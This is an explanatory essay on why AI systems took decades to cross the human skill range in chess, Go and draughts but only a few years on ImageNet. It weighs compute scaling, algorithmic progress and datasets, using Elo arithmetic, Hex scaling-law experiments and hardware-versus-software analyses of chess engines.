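# Why AI crossed the human skill range quickly in some domains and slowly in others

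## What has to be explained, and which causes are proposed?

Computer programs now beat the best human players of chess, Go and draughts, and they sort photographs into categories more accurately than people who have practised the task. Chess programs took about half a century to go from a beginner's strength to a world champion's, while image classifiers took about three years to go from the accuracy of an untrained person to that of a trained one. A domain's human range is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human. A crossing is the best AI system's passage through that range, measured here in calendar years.

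AI Impacts (2020), a research group that studies the future of AI, timed five crossings:

| Domain | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| English draughts | about 1956: Arthur Samuel's program plays at beginner level or better | 1994: Chinook draws six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957: Bernstein's program, with a rating of about 800 | 2006: Rybka 1.2, at 2902, passes Garry Kasparov's 2851 | about 49 |
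| Go | before 1987: programs outplay beginners | 2017: AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked player | more than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game of strategy) | 1998: simple bots can beat new players | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 20, to high professional level only |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012: 15.3% error, better than untrained people | 2015: 4.5% error, better than a trained person | 3 |

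The long crossings count against an old expectation that AI would cross the human range quickly. The expectation rests on an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, so the distance from a dull person to Einstein is short on any scale that also includes a mouse. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) compared that argument with the record, which showed computers taking decades in field after field, and asked how to reconcile the two.

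Recent general-purpose models look more like the fast case. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared models with people on technical and scientific benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). By its estimate, the leading models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. A commenter objected that average people and experts still have jobs, so the names of the levels overstate what the models can do. That seems right, since answering benchmark questions is a small part of an expert's work, and the analysis describes the human data as sparse. Even so, moving from average to expert level on these benchmarks in about three years is fast compared with chess.

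### Where the clock starts

Much of the contrast in the table depends on which starting date is chosen. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and on the measure used here a program gets five guesses at the category of each picture. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people tried the task, with accuracies between 74% and 89% and a median of 81%. No program in the ImageNet contest did as well until 2012, and by then image classifiers had existed for at least 14 years. Programs took 17 years from LeNet, a pioneering neural network of 1998, to reach trained human level.

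The top of the human range on ImageNet is also uncertain. Nobody trains for ImageNet as people train for chess, so the top is taken to be the 5.1% error rate of the better of two annotators who had practised on a few hundred images. That range is probably narrower than a chess range that ends at Kasparov.

Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play, according to Grace (2020) in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. The part from strong amateur to superhuman took only about five years. Human beginners start at about 30 kyu, count down to 1 kyu, then rise through the amateur dan grades to 7 dan, with the professional grades above. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs had gained about one stone, roughly one amateur grade, per year for three decades. At that pace, the 36 steps from 30 kyu to 7 dan would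 take 36 years. By the early 2010s the best programs held dan grades, and Silver (2016) described the programs that came before AlphaGo as strong amateurs.

Jeopardy! is a similar case. According to AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, programs went from the lower end of champion level to beyond the world champion in two or three years, but probably took a decade or more to cross the whole human range.

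AI sometimes takes longest to cover the last part of the human skill range. Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from images of the back of the eye. The first algorithm for the task, in 1996, caught 88.4% of cases and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy eyes, while specialists averaged 82% and 95%. It took until 2016 for a Google system to match a group of eight ophthalmologists on both measures. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives about ten years for this progress, although the 1996 and 2016 results are twenty years apart.

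The two-decade figure for StarCraft covers two games, starting with the 1998 original and ending with its sequel, StarCraft II. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, based the starting level on private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots. The finish is also disputed. Many observers credited AlphaStar's victory to a speed and accuracy of control that no human has. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought they were mostly right but found the comparison harder than it looks. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 players on public servers (*AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, Scientific American), which still left some humans ahead of it.

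The early dates for the board games are not much firmer. The rating of 800 for 1957 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) could not trace its source. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes its own data as "somewhat unreliable". An error of five years hardly matters to a figure of 49 years, but it would make a figure of 3 years useless.

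Go, ImageNet, StarCraft and retinopathy all reached their end points between 2015 and 2018, although their starting points ranged from before 1987 to 2012. This clustering does not depend on which starting points are chosen. Four cases are few, and StarCraft's end point is below the top of the human range, but finishes this close together are more likely to reflect something the domains shared in those years than four separate histories.

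### A scale for playing strength

Chess players measure strength by the Elo rating, which turns the difference between two players into a prediction of their results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A player with a 200-point rating lead should collect about 76% of the points, because the exponent is −0.5, ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* expresses the same rule in odds, with a 400-point lead making a player ten times more likely to win than to lose.

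If the machine and human rating lists shared a scale, Rybka's 51-point lead over Kasparov in 2006 would mean it could be expected to score about 57% of the points against him. That assumption is doubtful, because Elo ratings measure differences within a pool of players who play one another. Kasparov had already lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but one match cannot establish which side had the higher rating. Using that match instead of the rating lists to mark the end of the chess crossing would shorten it to 40 years.

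Image classification has no equivalent scale, and the choice of measure can change how fast progress appears. Between 2012 and 2015, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.7% to 95.5%. That gain of about 11 percentage points sounds modest, but it cut the error rate by a factor of 3.4. Grace notes more generally that progress that slows on one measure is always accelerating on some other.

### The candidates

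Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, names algorithms, compute and data as the drivers of machine learning and describes their relative importance as poorly understood. With the explanations that other people have put forward, the list of proposed causes is longer:

- Computing power grew, so that systems could use more compute, which means arithmetic operations or, in game search, positions examined.
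- Programmers made algorithmic progress: they got better performance from the same compute and data.
- Systems generated their own practice through self-play (training on games against themselves or their earlier versions) inside a simulator, a program that reproduces the rules of a domain.
- Researchers assembled large datasets, collections of examples from which a system can learn.
- In some fields a computer can check answers automatically, as a proof checker does in mathematics, and so supply a training signal without human graders.
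- Pretraining, a first and general round of training on a very large body of text or other data, raised many skills together.
- Money and large teams reached problems that had belonged to hobbyists and small university groups, who wrote most of the Go programs of the early 2010s.
- Prizes and shared benchmarks drew effort towards a target that everyone could measure.

### Three ways to shorten a crossing

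A little arithmetic helps to keep these causes apart. Suppose that a program gains b Elo points each time its compute doubles, that its compute doubles every d years, and that the human range is R points wide. Then

crossing time = (R / b) × d

In an invented example, the human range spans 2,000 points, each doubling of compute adds 100 points, and compute doubles every two years, so the crossing takes 40 years. If higher spending makes compute double every year instead, the crossing takes 20 years. It also takes 20 years if compute still doubles every two years but each doubling adds 200 points. These two causes can't be told apart from the crossing time alone, because for a given range it depends only on the ratio of the doubling time, d, to the points gained per doubling, b. The same calculation works for training examples or researchers' hours, as long as each doubling brings a steady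 gain. In practice, the gains often shrink as a program gets stronger.

A new method can also exploit an overhang, which is a stock of compute, data or other inputs that current methods leave unused. In the invented example, a method that exploits ten doublings of idle compute adds 1,000 points at once and shortens the crossing by 20 years, with no change in the world's supply of computers that year. Progress should then return to its old pace, unless the method also increases the gain from each doubling or its success attracts new funding.

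Ideas can go unused for years too. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* looked at six of the most publicised advances in AI since the 1990s, from speech recognition to Atari games. On average, each came about eighteen years after its key algorithm was published but less than three years after its key dataset became available. On this account, the algorithms already existed and the arrival of a dataset triggered each advance. However, the comparison leaves out growth in computing power, even for Deep Blue, where it credits a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games. It also omits every dataset that appeared without a breakthrough in the next three years. Souza, Geuna and Rodriguez (2024) do consider hardware. They argue that neural-network ideas from the second half of the twentieth century succeeded once computing power was no longer the main bottleneck and researchers had labelled datasets to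 develop them on.

### Telling the causes apart

The cleanest test runs the same program with different amounts of compute. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine BELLE against each other to try to isolate the effect of speed, and later experimenters gave the Go program Pachi more or fewer simulated games per move. Such tests directly measure how much doubling the compute improves play, but only for one program and over the range tested.

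Experimenters measure algorithmic progress by running old and new programs on the same machine. Successive versions of CPLEX, a solver for optimisation problems, were tested on the same 1,852 problems, apparently on fixed hardware, and chess enthusiasts rate several generations of an engine on equivalent computers. But programmers write for the machines they have. An old program may not make full use of a modern processor, and a modern program may be useless on an old one, so the measured gain can depend on which machine is used.

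Another test removes one component from a finished system. For example, an experimenter might switch off the search in a Go program that combines a neural network with tree search (a look-ahead through possible continuations) and measure how many Elo points the program loses. But the losses from removing each component need not add up to the program's total strength. If the program needs both components to have any strength, removing either one will seem to account for all of it.

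Researchers can't run controlled experiments on causes such as prizes or the arrival of a wealthy company, so they have to compare domains that differ in a single cause. This evidence is the weakest, because domains seldom differ in only one. For example, ImageNet and retinopathy detection are both image classification tasks, but they differ in their data, the number of people working on them and the human standard that programs had to meet.

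The causes also tend to arrive together, because a success attracts money, which pays for compute and for staff who find better algorithms. Late in 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates chess programs, moved some of its tests to faster computers just as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the top rating jumped. That list's top rating alone couldn't show how much of the jump came from the hardware and how much from the program. Grace concluded that each had produced a large jump. Two other lists jumped at about the same time without a change of computers, which suggested an effect from the program, and the average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, which suggested an effect from the hardware. Most histories don't offer comparisons that separate the causes in this way.

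The famous domains are not a fair sample either. Grace warns that people report on algorithms whose progress is unusually fast or slow, and that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones. She therefore trusts competitions planned in advance more than examples picked afterwards. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, tried to avoid the problem by drawing on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers from across computer science. About half of the algorithm families they studied had improved little or not at all, and 14% had improved enough to transform their use.

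Lists of crossing times are also biased towards board games and towards domains where machines have already crossed the human range. In its survey of the human range, AI Impacts placed robots in the fumbling and slow part on some manual tasks, and cited an estimate that robotic grasping had come less than one percent of the way to human level in twenty years. A domain like that has no crossing time, so it drops out of the comparison.

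## How much playing strength does extra compute buy?

A chess program that looks further ahead plays better, but each further level of look-ahead takes much more compute than the one before. A level, which chess programmers call a ply, is one move by one player. To go from three levels to four, a program has to consider the replies to every position it reached at the third. Most positions offer dozens of legal moves, but the work grows by a smaller factor because programs skip continuations that cannot change their choice. Levy and Newborn, two writers on computer chess whose figures Grace reports, estimated that a program needs about six times the speed to search one level deeper. Searching four levels deeper would then take 6⁴, or about 1,300, times as much compute.

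If every level adds the same number of Elo points, strength grows with the logarithm of compute. Each sixfold increase in compute then adds one level and the same number of points, however much compute the program already had. A doubling adds log 2 / log 6, or about 0.39, of a level, and a tenfold increase adds about 1.3 levels. These conversions allow comparisons between experiments that varied depth and experiments that varied speed.

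### Chess and Go programs with more time to think

In Ken Thompson's first experiment with the chess machine BELLE, published in 1982, versions searching three to eight levels deep each played 20 games against a version searching one level deeper. The extra level was worth an average of 246 rating points. In a second experiment, Thompson and Joe Condon paired all the versions from four to nine levels, and the average gain was 217 points per level. Levy and Newborn summarised Thompson's results as around 200 points per level between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, with smaller gains above 2,000 points and seven levels. If each extra level takes six times the compute, 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of compute.

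Matches of 20 games are very short for measuring differences in playing strength. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed BELLE and the experiments that followed it and concluded that none had enough games to measure such a difference with confidence. He estimates the standard error of a fractional score w over n games as √(w(1 − w)/n). If a version wins 15 points out of 20, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, the standard error is 0.097. The 95% range for its true expected score is therefore 56% to 94%, or a lead of about 40 to 480 Elo points. Such a match could not detect a drop in the gain per level from 200 points to 150. Heinz thought that at least 1,000 games per match were necessary.

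He then ran seven matches of at least 1,050 games each, in which the commercial program Fritz 6 played against itself with one side searching one level deeper. The depths ranged from 5 to 12 levels. The results showed diminishing returns with 95% confidence. As the searches got deeper, the version with the extra level won fewer games and drew more, while its rate of losses stayed about the same. So Thompson was probably right that the gains shrink, although his own matches were too short to establish it. Tests of modern chess engines also show diminishing returns.

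The size of the gain per doubling in chess is less certain than its shape. The parallel program Zugzwang gained 109 points per doubling of search speed over nine doublings, and TechMate gained 156 per doubling of search time, but both experiments included matches of 50 games or fewer. Heinz also regarded it as unresolved whether rating gaps between two copies of one program match the gaps that the same versions would show against varied opponents.

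Go programs of the same era searched differently, but their gains followed a similar pattern. To choose a move, they finished the game many times in quick simulations, called playouts, and preferred moves that tended to lead to wins. The number of playouts per move is a good proxy for compute. Besides the 2011 Pachi tests, Grace reports tests from 2008 that repeatedly doubled the compute given to MoGo, then among the best programs, and to the much weaker FatMan. The gains were about 100 Elo points per doubling and shrank as the doublings continued. Near the middle of the range, a program won about 65% of its games against itself with half the compute, close to the 64% that the Elo formula gives for a 100-point lead.

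How much extra compute helped depended on the hardware and the program. Pachi gained less from extra playouts when they ran on a cluster of machines without fast shared memory. The experimenters had to give FatMan, the weaker program, 1,024 playouts per move to start level with MoGo at 64, so four doublings made up for the difference between the programs at that point in the range.

### Training compute and the size of the board

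All of these experiments varied test-time compute, the compute that a finished program uses on each move. Programs that learn also need training compute, which their makers use once, to build the player. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the effect of both on the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are simple enough to run very fast on a graphics card, and the board can be any size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

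Jones trained about 200 neural networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns entirely by playing itself, guided by a tree search. The networks ranged from a single layer of one neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and their training runs varied in length. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and ran about 700 million games between them to rate them. To anchor the scale, he matched the best agents against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set perfect play at zero.

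For each board size, Jones plotted the highest rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. The curve is flat at first, because the agents play no better than random. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. As it rises, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 500 Elo points. When Jones instead rated every agent by its games against one top agent, the results were noisier and the gain was 600 points, so the figure depends somewhat on how the ratings are calculated.

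Each row added to a Hex board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so going from 3×3 to 9×9 took 7⁶, or about 118,000, times as much. An agent could still learn perfect play on the 9×9 board in just under three hours on one graphics card. If the factor of seven held for the larger boards people play on, perfect play on a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times the compute of 9×9, although beating the best humans doesn't require perfect play.

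The gap between random and perfect play also grows with board size. Jones gives the increase as 500 points per row in his summary, but his fitted parameters give about 270. The lower figure agrees much better with the roughly 2,000 points he reports for the whole gap on a 9×9 board.

This is a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute. Jones tested it by fitting the curves on small boards only, and they predicted the results on larger boards well. The error fell exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. He also looked for jumps in performance that might mark the moment when a network learned some key idea, and found none. In Hex, at least, agents improved gradually from random to perfect play, and the compute this took could be estimated in advance from smaller boards.

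### Why twice the compute might win two thirds of the games

Jones offered a memorable version of his result: an agent needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the time. He compared it with a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. Suppose player A draws 200 numbers and player B draws 100. Each of the 300 is equally likely to be the highest, and A holds 200 of them, so A wins with probability 2/3. In general,

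P(A wins) = C_A / (C_A + C_B)

where C_A and C_B are the players' amounts of compute. Perhaps, Jones suggested, an agent has a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the player who finds the better strategy wins.

The toy model has the same form as the Elo formula if a player's rating is 400 × log₁₀(C), where C is the player's compute. Doubling compute is then worth 400 × 0.301, or 120 points, and a tenfold increase is worth 400. Jones measured 500 points for a tenfold increase, which makes a doubling worth about 150 points and gives an expected score of 70%, compared with 67% in the toy model. The gap grows at larger ratios. With ten times the compute, the stronger player loses one game in 11 under the toy model and about one in 19 at the measured slope. Jones said that on his evidence the resemblance could only be considered a coincidence, and that he wanted to see whether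 it held in other games.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, provided the comparison. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. They wrote the expected score as

E_A = 1 / (1 + (C_B / C_A)^α)

The exponent α is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. It is 1 in the toy model, and Neumann and Gros estimate it at about 1.3 for Jones's data. They found 0.55 for both of the games they studied themselves, which means 220 points per tenfold increase and about 66 per doubling. At that rate, a player with twice its opponent's compute would win 59% of the points, compared with two thirds in the toy model.

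Jones's law kept its form in Connect Four and Pentago, where ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until they neared perfect play. The rate of increase differed from the one in Hex, and Neumann and Gros could not say why. The cause could be the games or the networks, since Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made theirs wider. The number of available moves seems unlikely to be the main reason. Connect Four and Pentago gave the same exponent, even though a player has at most 7 moves to choose from in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago. Neumann and Gros also left most of their training settings untuned and warned that tuning could change the exponents, so a slope measured this way depends on both the game and the training method.

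### Training longer or searching more

Jones measured how much training compute could substitute for test-time compute. His agents examined 64 positions, or nodes, per move during training. On the 9×9 board, he let the trained agents examine between 1 and 512. He found that with ten times the training compute, an agent could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute.

Suppose an agent reaches a certain rating with one unit of training compute and 225 units of test-time compute per move, where one unit of test-time compute is enough for a single-node search. With ten units of training compute, an agent can reach the same rating using 15 units per move. With a hundred, it needs only one unit per move and plays the move its network recommends. More training can't reduce test-time compute any further, because a search needs at least one node.

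Using ten times the training compute to cut search compute to a fifteenth saves compute overall only if the agent will play enough moves. If T is the original training compute and S is all the compute the agent would ever use for search, the exchange changes the total from T + S to 10T + S/15, which is lower only if S is more than about 9.6 times T. Few board-game programs come near that point. A network big enough for perfect play on a 9×9 board uses about 500,000 operations to evaluate a position, so a 64-node search for one move uses about 32 million. By Jones's fitted curve, training to perfect play takes on the order of 10¹⁶ operations, roughly equal to the search compute for several hundred million moves.

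That difference in scale made the result surprising to Jones. He had thought of test-time compute as much smaller than training compute and had not expected one to replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might meet. A little compute used on one position can therefore improve that move as much as a great deal of compute used on training. This does not explain the rate of fifteen for ten, which comes from one game on one size of board and can't simply be applied to language models that reason at length before answering.

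When thinking time is fixed, a larger network can examine fewer positions per move because it needs more operations to evaluate each one. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four agents the same compute per move, strength rose with network size at first, but this trend did not hold for the largest networks. With more compute per move, the trend continued up to larger network sizes. A long training run can therefore produce a network that is too slow to use well in a timed game.

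### Where the straight line breaks

Extra training compute usually goes partly into a larger network, which does not always make an agent stronger. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents on checkers (English draughts) and on Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not what limited the agents' strength.

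They explain this by how often positions recur. Positions in AlphaZero's games roughly follow Zipf's law, which means that a position's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. The tenth most common position, for example, turns up about a tenth as often as the most common one. The networks learned common positions best. In Connect Four and Pentago these are mostly openings, because the board fills up and later positions become more varied. In checkers and Oware, players remove pieces until hardly any are left, so the same few endings recur. The larger Oware networks got better at these endings and worse at openings. The gain doesn't make up for the loss, because even a simple search can find the right move in an almost empty position.

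The evidence is stronger for Oware than for checkers, where the shift towards endings is more gradual and harder to see in the data. Leaving the late moves out of training did not solve the problem in Oware, though. Chess and Go should be less affected, because a typical game of either ends with many pieces or stones still on the board.

Curves can bend for other reasons too. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared formulas for predicting how neural networks improve with scale. A curve made of several straight segments, smoothly joined on logarithmic axes, gave the best predictions for 69% of a set of image-classification tasks, while the best of the simpler formulas did so for only 14%. Jones's curves already have two bends, one where learning begins and one at perfect play, and the slope between them is little help in predicting when the next bend will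 come.

### From Elo points to years

These measured rates can replace the invented one in the crossing-time formula, (R / b) × d. The table applies them to a range of 2,000 points, assuming each rate stays constant. It mixes training compute with test-time compute, so it compares rates of improvement but does not rank the methods.

| Experiment | Compute varied | Elo per doubling | Elo per tenfold | Years if compute doubles every 2 years | Years if it doubles every 6 months |
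|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BELLE, chess, at 200 points per level | test-time | 77 | 257 | 52 | 13 |
| Pachi, MoGo and FatMan, Go | test-time | 100 | 332 | 40 | 10 |
| Jones, Hex | training | 150 | 500 | 27 | 7 |
| Neumann and Gros, Connect Four and Pentago | training | 66 | 220 | 60 | 15 |

The crossing time differs by a factor of a little over two between the slowest and fastest rates of improvement with compute. It differs by a factor of four depending on whether compute doubles every two years or every six months. A narrow range can still be slow to cross. The weakest Connect Four agent was almost 1,200 points below perfect play, while random play in 9×9 Hex was about 2,000 points below. At the measured rates, crossing the Connect Four range would still take about five and a half tenfold increases in compute, compared with only four for Hex.

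Making a game harder delays perfect play by a predictable amount. Jones found that each row added to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If available compute doubles every two years, each added row would therefore delay perfect play by about five and a half years.

For chess, the BELLE rate gives a suspiciously good answer. Bernstein's program was rated 800 and Kasparov 2,851, a gap of about 2,050 points. At 77 points per doubling and two years per doubling, closing that gap would take 53 years, and it actually took about 49. But the calculation assumes that gains stayed at 200 points per level long after they had begun to shrink, and it attributes none of the improvement to better programs. Levy and Newborn had the same problem when they checked their estimate against history. Between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 points for each level that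 faster hardware added, which seemed to confirm the estimate. Grace pointed out that it could be right only if chess software had made almost no progress in those eleven years, which she found implausible.

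## Was it hardware or software that made chess programs superhuman?

Studies of computer chess differ widely on how much hardware contributed. Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso found in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) that computing power explains 88% of the variation in strength among 31 chess programs. Grace thought hardware had probably supplied about half of the progress. In 2021 Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, ran old and new programs on the same machines and credited compute with about 50% of the gain over ten years but only 23% over twenty-five.

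Much of the disagreement is about the part of the gain that appears only when better software runs on a faster machine. Each method attributes that part to a different cause.

### Two lines that rise together

Thompson and colleagues collected the ratings and search speeds of chess programs from Bernstein's in 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and the later ones from a championship in which programs play each other. They fitted a line to Elo rating against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute went with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Deep Blue's designers had used a similar figure, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed, when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov.

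The compute that chess programs used grew by 38% a year on average, which is 0.14 of a tenfold increase. The yearly gain that goes with it is therefore

0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 Elo points

Programs gained 37.6 rating points a year in total, so by this estimate compute accounted for about 90% of the progress. At that rate, closing the 2,051-point gap between Bernstein's program and Kasparov would have taken 55 years, and it actually took 49. The similarity between these figures is not independent evidence, because the rate was calculated from the same history.

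The 88% measures how closely the programs lie to the fitted line, while this 90% measures compute's share of their gains. The two measures differ more in Go. Compute explains only 49% of the variation among 104 Go programs, but it would account for about 85% of their gains. Their compute grew by 0.29 of a tenfold increase a year after 1990, which adds 71 points a year at 246 points per tenfold increase, and they gained an average of 84 points a year over a somewhat longer period. The 49% is close to Grace's estimate of about half for Go, but it is low mostly because of scatter. Go programs typically lay about 396 points from the line, compared with 180 for chess programs.

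A close fit cannot separate compute from anything else that improved steadily over the same years. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute really adds b points to any given program, that programmers add s points a year with better software, and that compute grows by g tenfold increases a year. A line fitted to compute alone will then have the slope

b + s/g

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds 120 Elo points, better software adds 17 points a year, and compute grows by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. The slope of Elo against compute would then be 241 points per tenfold increase, almost exactly what Thompson and colleagues found. Compute would appear to explain nearly all of the gain, although software supplied half of it.

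Two results make those invented numbers somewhat plausible. Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s, gained 274 points in Hippke's test from about 200 times the compute, or about 120 points per tenfold increase. BELLE gained around 257 points per tenfold increase, but at lower ratings. So the fitted slope may be about right for the weak programs of the 1970s and too steep for later ones.

The compute data also include some software progress. Thompson and colleagues measured chess compute in positions examined per second, and faster code raises that number on the same hardware.

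Thompson and colleagues concede that two rising trends would normally prove little about cause, so they rely on experiments by the engineers in each field. Weather forecasters, for example, let a model run past its deadline to see whether a bigger computer would help. Thompson and colleagues also point out that the owners of these systems paid steeply rising sums for computing power, which would make no sense if it didn't improve results. These are good arguments that compute improves performance, but they don't establish how much of the past improvement it caused. Thompson and colleagues say that compute's contribution implicitly includes "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also allow that chess after 1997 may be an exception to the argument from experiments, because the computers cost less after that year and programmers may therefore have taken less care to prove that extra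 computing power improved play.

Thompson and colleagues run a harder test in their appendix, checking whether bigger changes in compute went with bigger changes in strength. In chess, the estimate falls to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 55, and compute explains 3% of the variation. The result for Go is much stronger, at 209 points with a standard error of 37. They note that this test detects only immediate effects, while programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Still, the chess result means that the 88% figure is based mainly on the long-term rises in both compute and strength.

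Grace instead started with hardware. As Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, she estimated how many points each doubling of hardware added, counted the doublings, and attributed the remaining gain to software. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades. If hardware doubled every two years and each doubling added 30 to 60 points, a range Grace took from tests of the Rybka programs, then hardware accounted for 15 to 30 of those 50 points. Grace called such estimates very noisy. Her method also attributes to software any gain that needs both better software and faster hardware, because that gain is part of the remainder.

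### Old programs on new machines

Running an old program on a modern computer helps separate the effects of hardware and software, which improved over the same years. Hippke chose Rebel 6, which was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, a common processor in 1994. He played it against Stockfish 13, one of the strongest programs of 2021, with both on the same rented server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest. Hippke calculated a gap of 941 points, give or take 63, and subtracted it from Stockfish's rating of 3,630 to get 2,689 for Rebel on a modern machine.

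Stockfish on the server scored 1,215 points higher than Rebel on the Pentium. Faster hardware had given Rebel 274 of those points, or 23%, and Hippke credited the other 77% to algorithms.

His shorter comparison used two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times faster between those years. With eight times the compute, the old version closed 189 points of the 379-point gap between the two on a public rating list, hence the 50% figure. But the gap was 631 points in the developers' own tests, in which versions of Stockfish play each other, and this lowers hardware's share to 30%.

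Hippke attributed the difference between 50% and 23% to diminishing returns. An old program gains less from each successive doubling, so hardware's share shrinks as the interval grows. He concluded that no fixed percentage is a good answer. Both figures also depend on his choice to upgrade the hardware first and attribute the remaining gain to the new software.

To reverse the order, one needs the rating of a recent Stockfish on the 1994 machine.

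| | 90 MHz Pentium (1994) | Modern machine (about 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Recent Stockfish | roughly 2,850 to 2,950 (estimated) | 3,630 |

The estimate draws on Hippke (2021), *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started with Stockfish 8, a 2016 version rated 3,302 when it examined 17.5 million positions per move. He played it against itself with half the thinking time, repeated this with successive halvings, and added up the rating points lost. The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points, and the last, at about 4,000 positions per move, lowered it by 335. His table gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 2,802 at 68,000 positions per move and 2,977 at 137,000. Hippke put Rebel's old machine at 90,000 positions per move, which would give Stockfish 8 a rating of about 2,870.

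Using a middle value of 2,900 gives a quite different result. Better software on the old machine adds 485 points, and moving that software to the modern machine adds another 730, so hardware accounts for 60% of the total gain. Across the estimated range, hardware's share runs from 56% to 64%.

| Order of the upgrades | Gain from hardware | Gain from software | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
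| Hardware first | 274 | 941 | 23% |
| Software first | 730 | 485 | 60% |

Of the total gain of 1,215 points, newer hardware alone adds 274 and newer software alone adds 485. The other 456 points, more than a third of the total, appear only when a recent program runs on a recent machine, so whichever upgrade is counted second gets the credit for them. Averaging the two orders, a convention that game theorists call the Shapley value, would give hardware 41% of the total, but this simply splits the shared gain equally.

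The numbers in the table are rough. Rebel's rating of 2,415 is from the Swedish list and Stockfish's 3,630 is from another, and the two lists may rate the same program differently. The lower row mixes Stockfish 8 with Stockfish 13. The gap of 941 points is based on 18 draws.

The fourth entry is the weakest. Hippke's chart shows Stockfish 8 reaching Kasparov's level only on a 1997 PC, so its rating on a 1994 machine might be below 2,850. But he also lists Stockfish 8 as searching 6,200 positions a second on a slightly slower Pentium. At that speed, it would examine about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move that his ratings assume, which suggests a rating near 2,980. Lowering the entry from 2,900 to 2,700 would raise hardware's share in the second calculation from 60% to 77%.

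The order still matters, because the two orders would agree only if Stockfish rated 3,356 on the 1994 Pentium, about 400 points above the top of the estimated range.

Comparing the old program on the new machine with the new program on the old machine avoids having to divide the joint gain between hardware and software. Stockfish on the 1994 Pentium rates about 200 points above Rebel on the modern server, though the uncertainty in the fourth entry could erase that lead. If the rating scales are at all comparable, Rebel was still about 160 points below Kasparov's peak after a quarter-century of faster hardware, while better software from the same period would have brought a mid-1990s PC close to his level or slightly above it.

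### Software written for bigger computers

Programmers could not simply have written Stockfish in 1994, because they developed it on and for later machines. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore divided progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He wanted to know how much faster software might improve if far more people or machines worked on it. Only the first part is relevant to that question, and he thought it was hard to isolate from public data.

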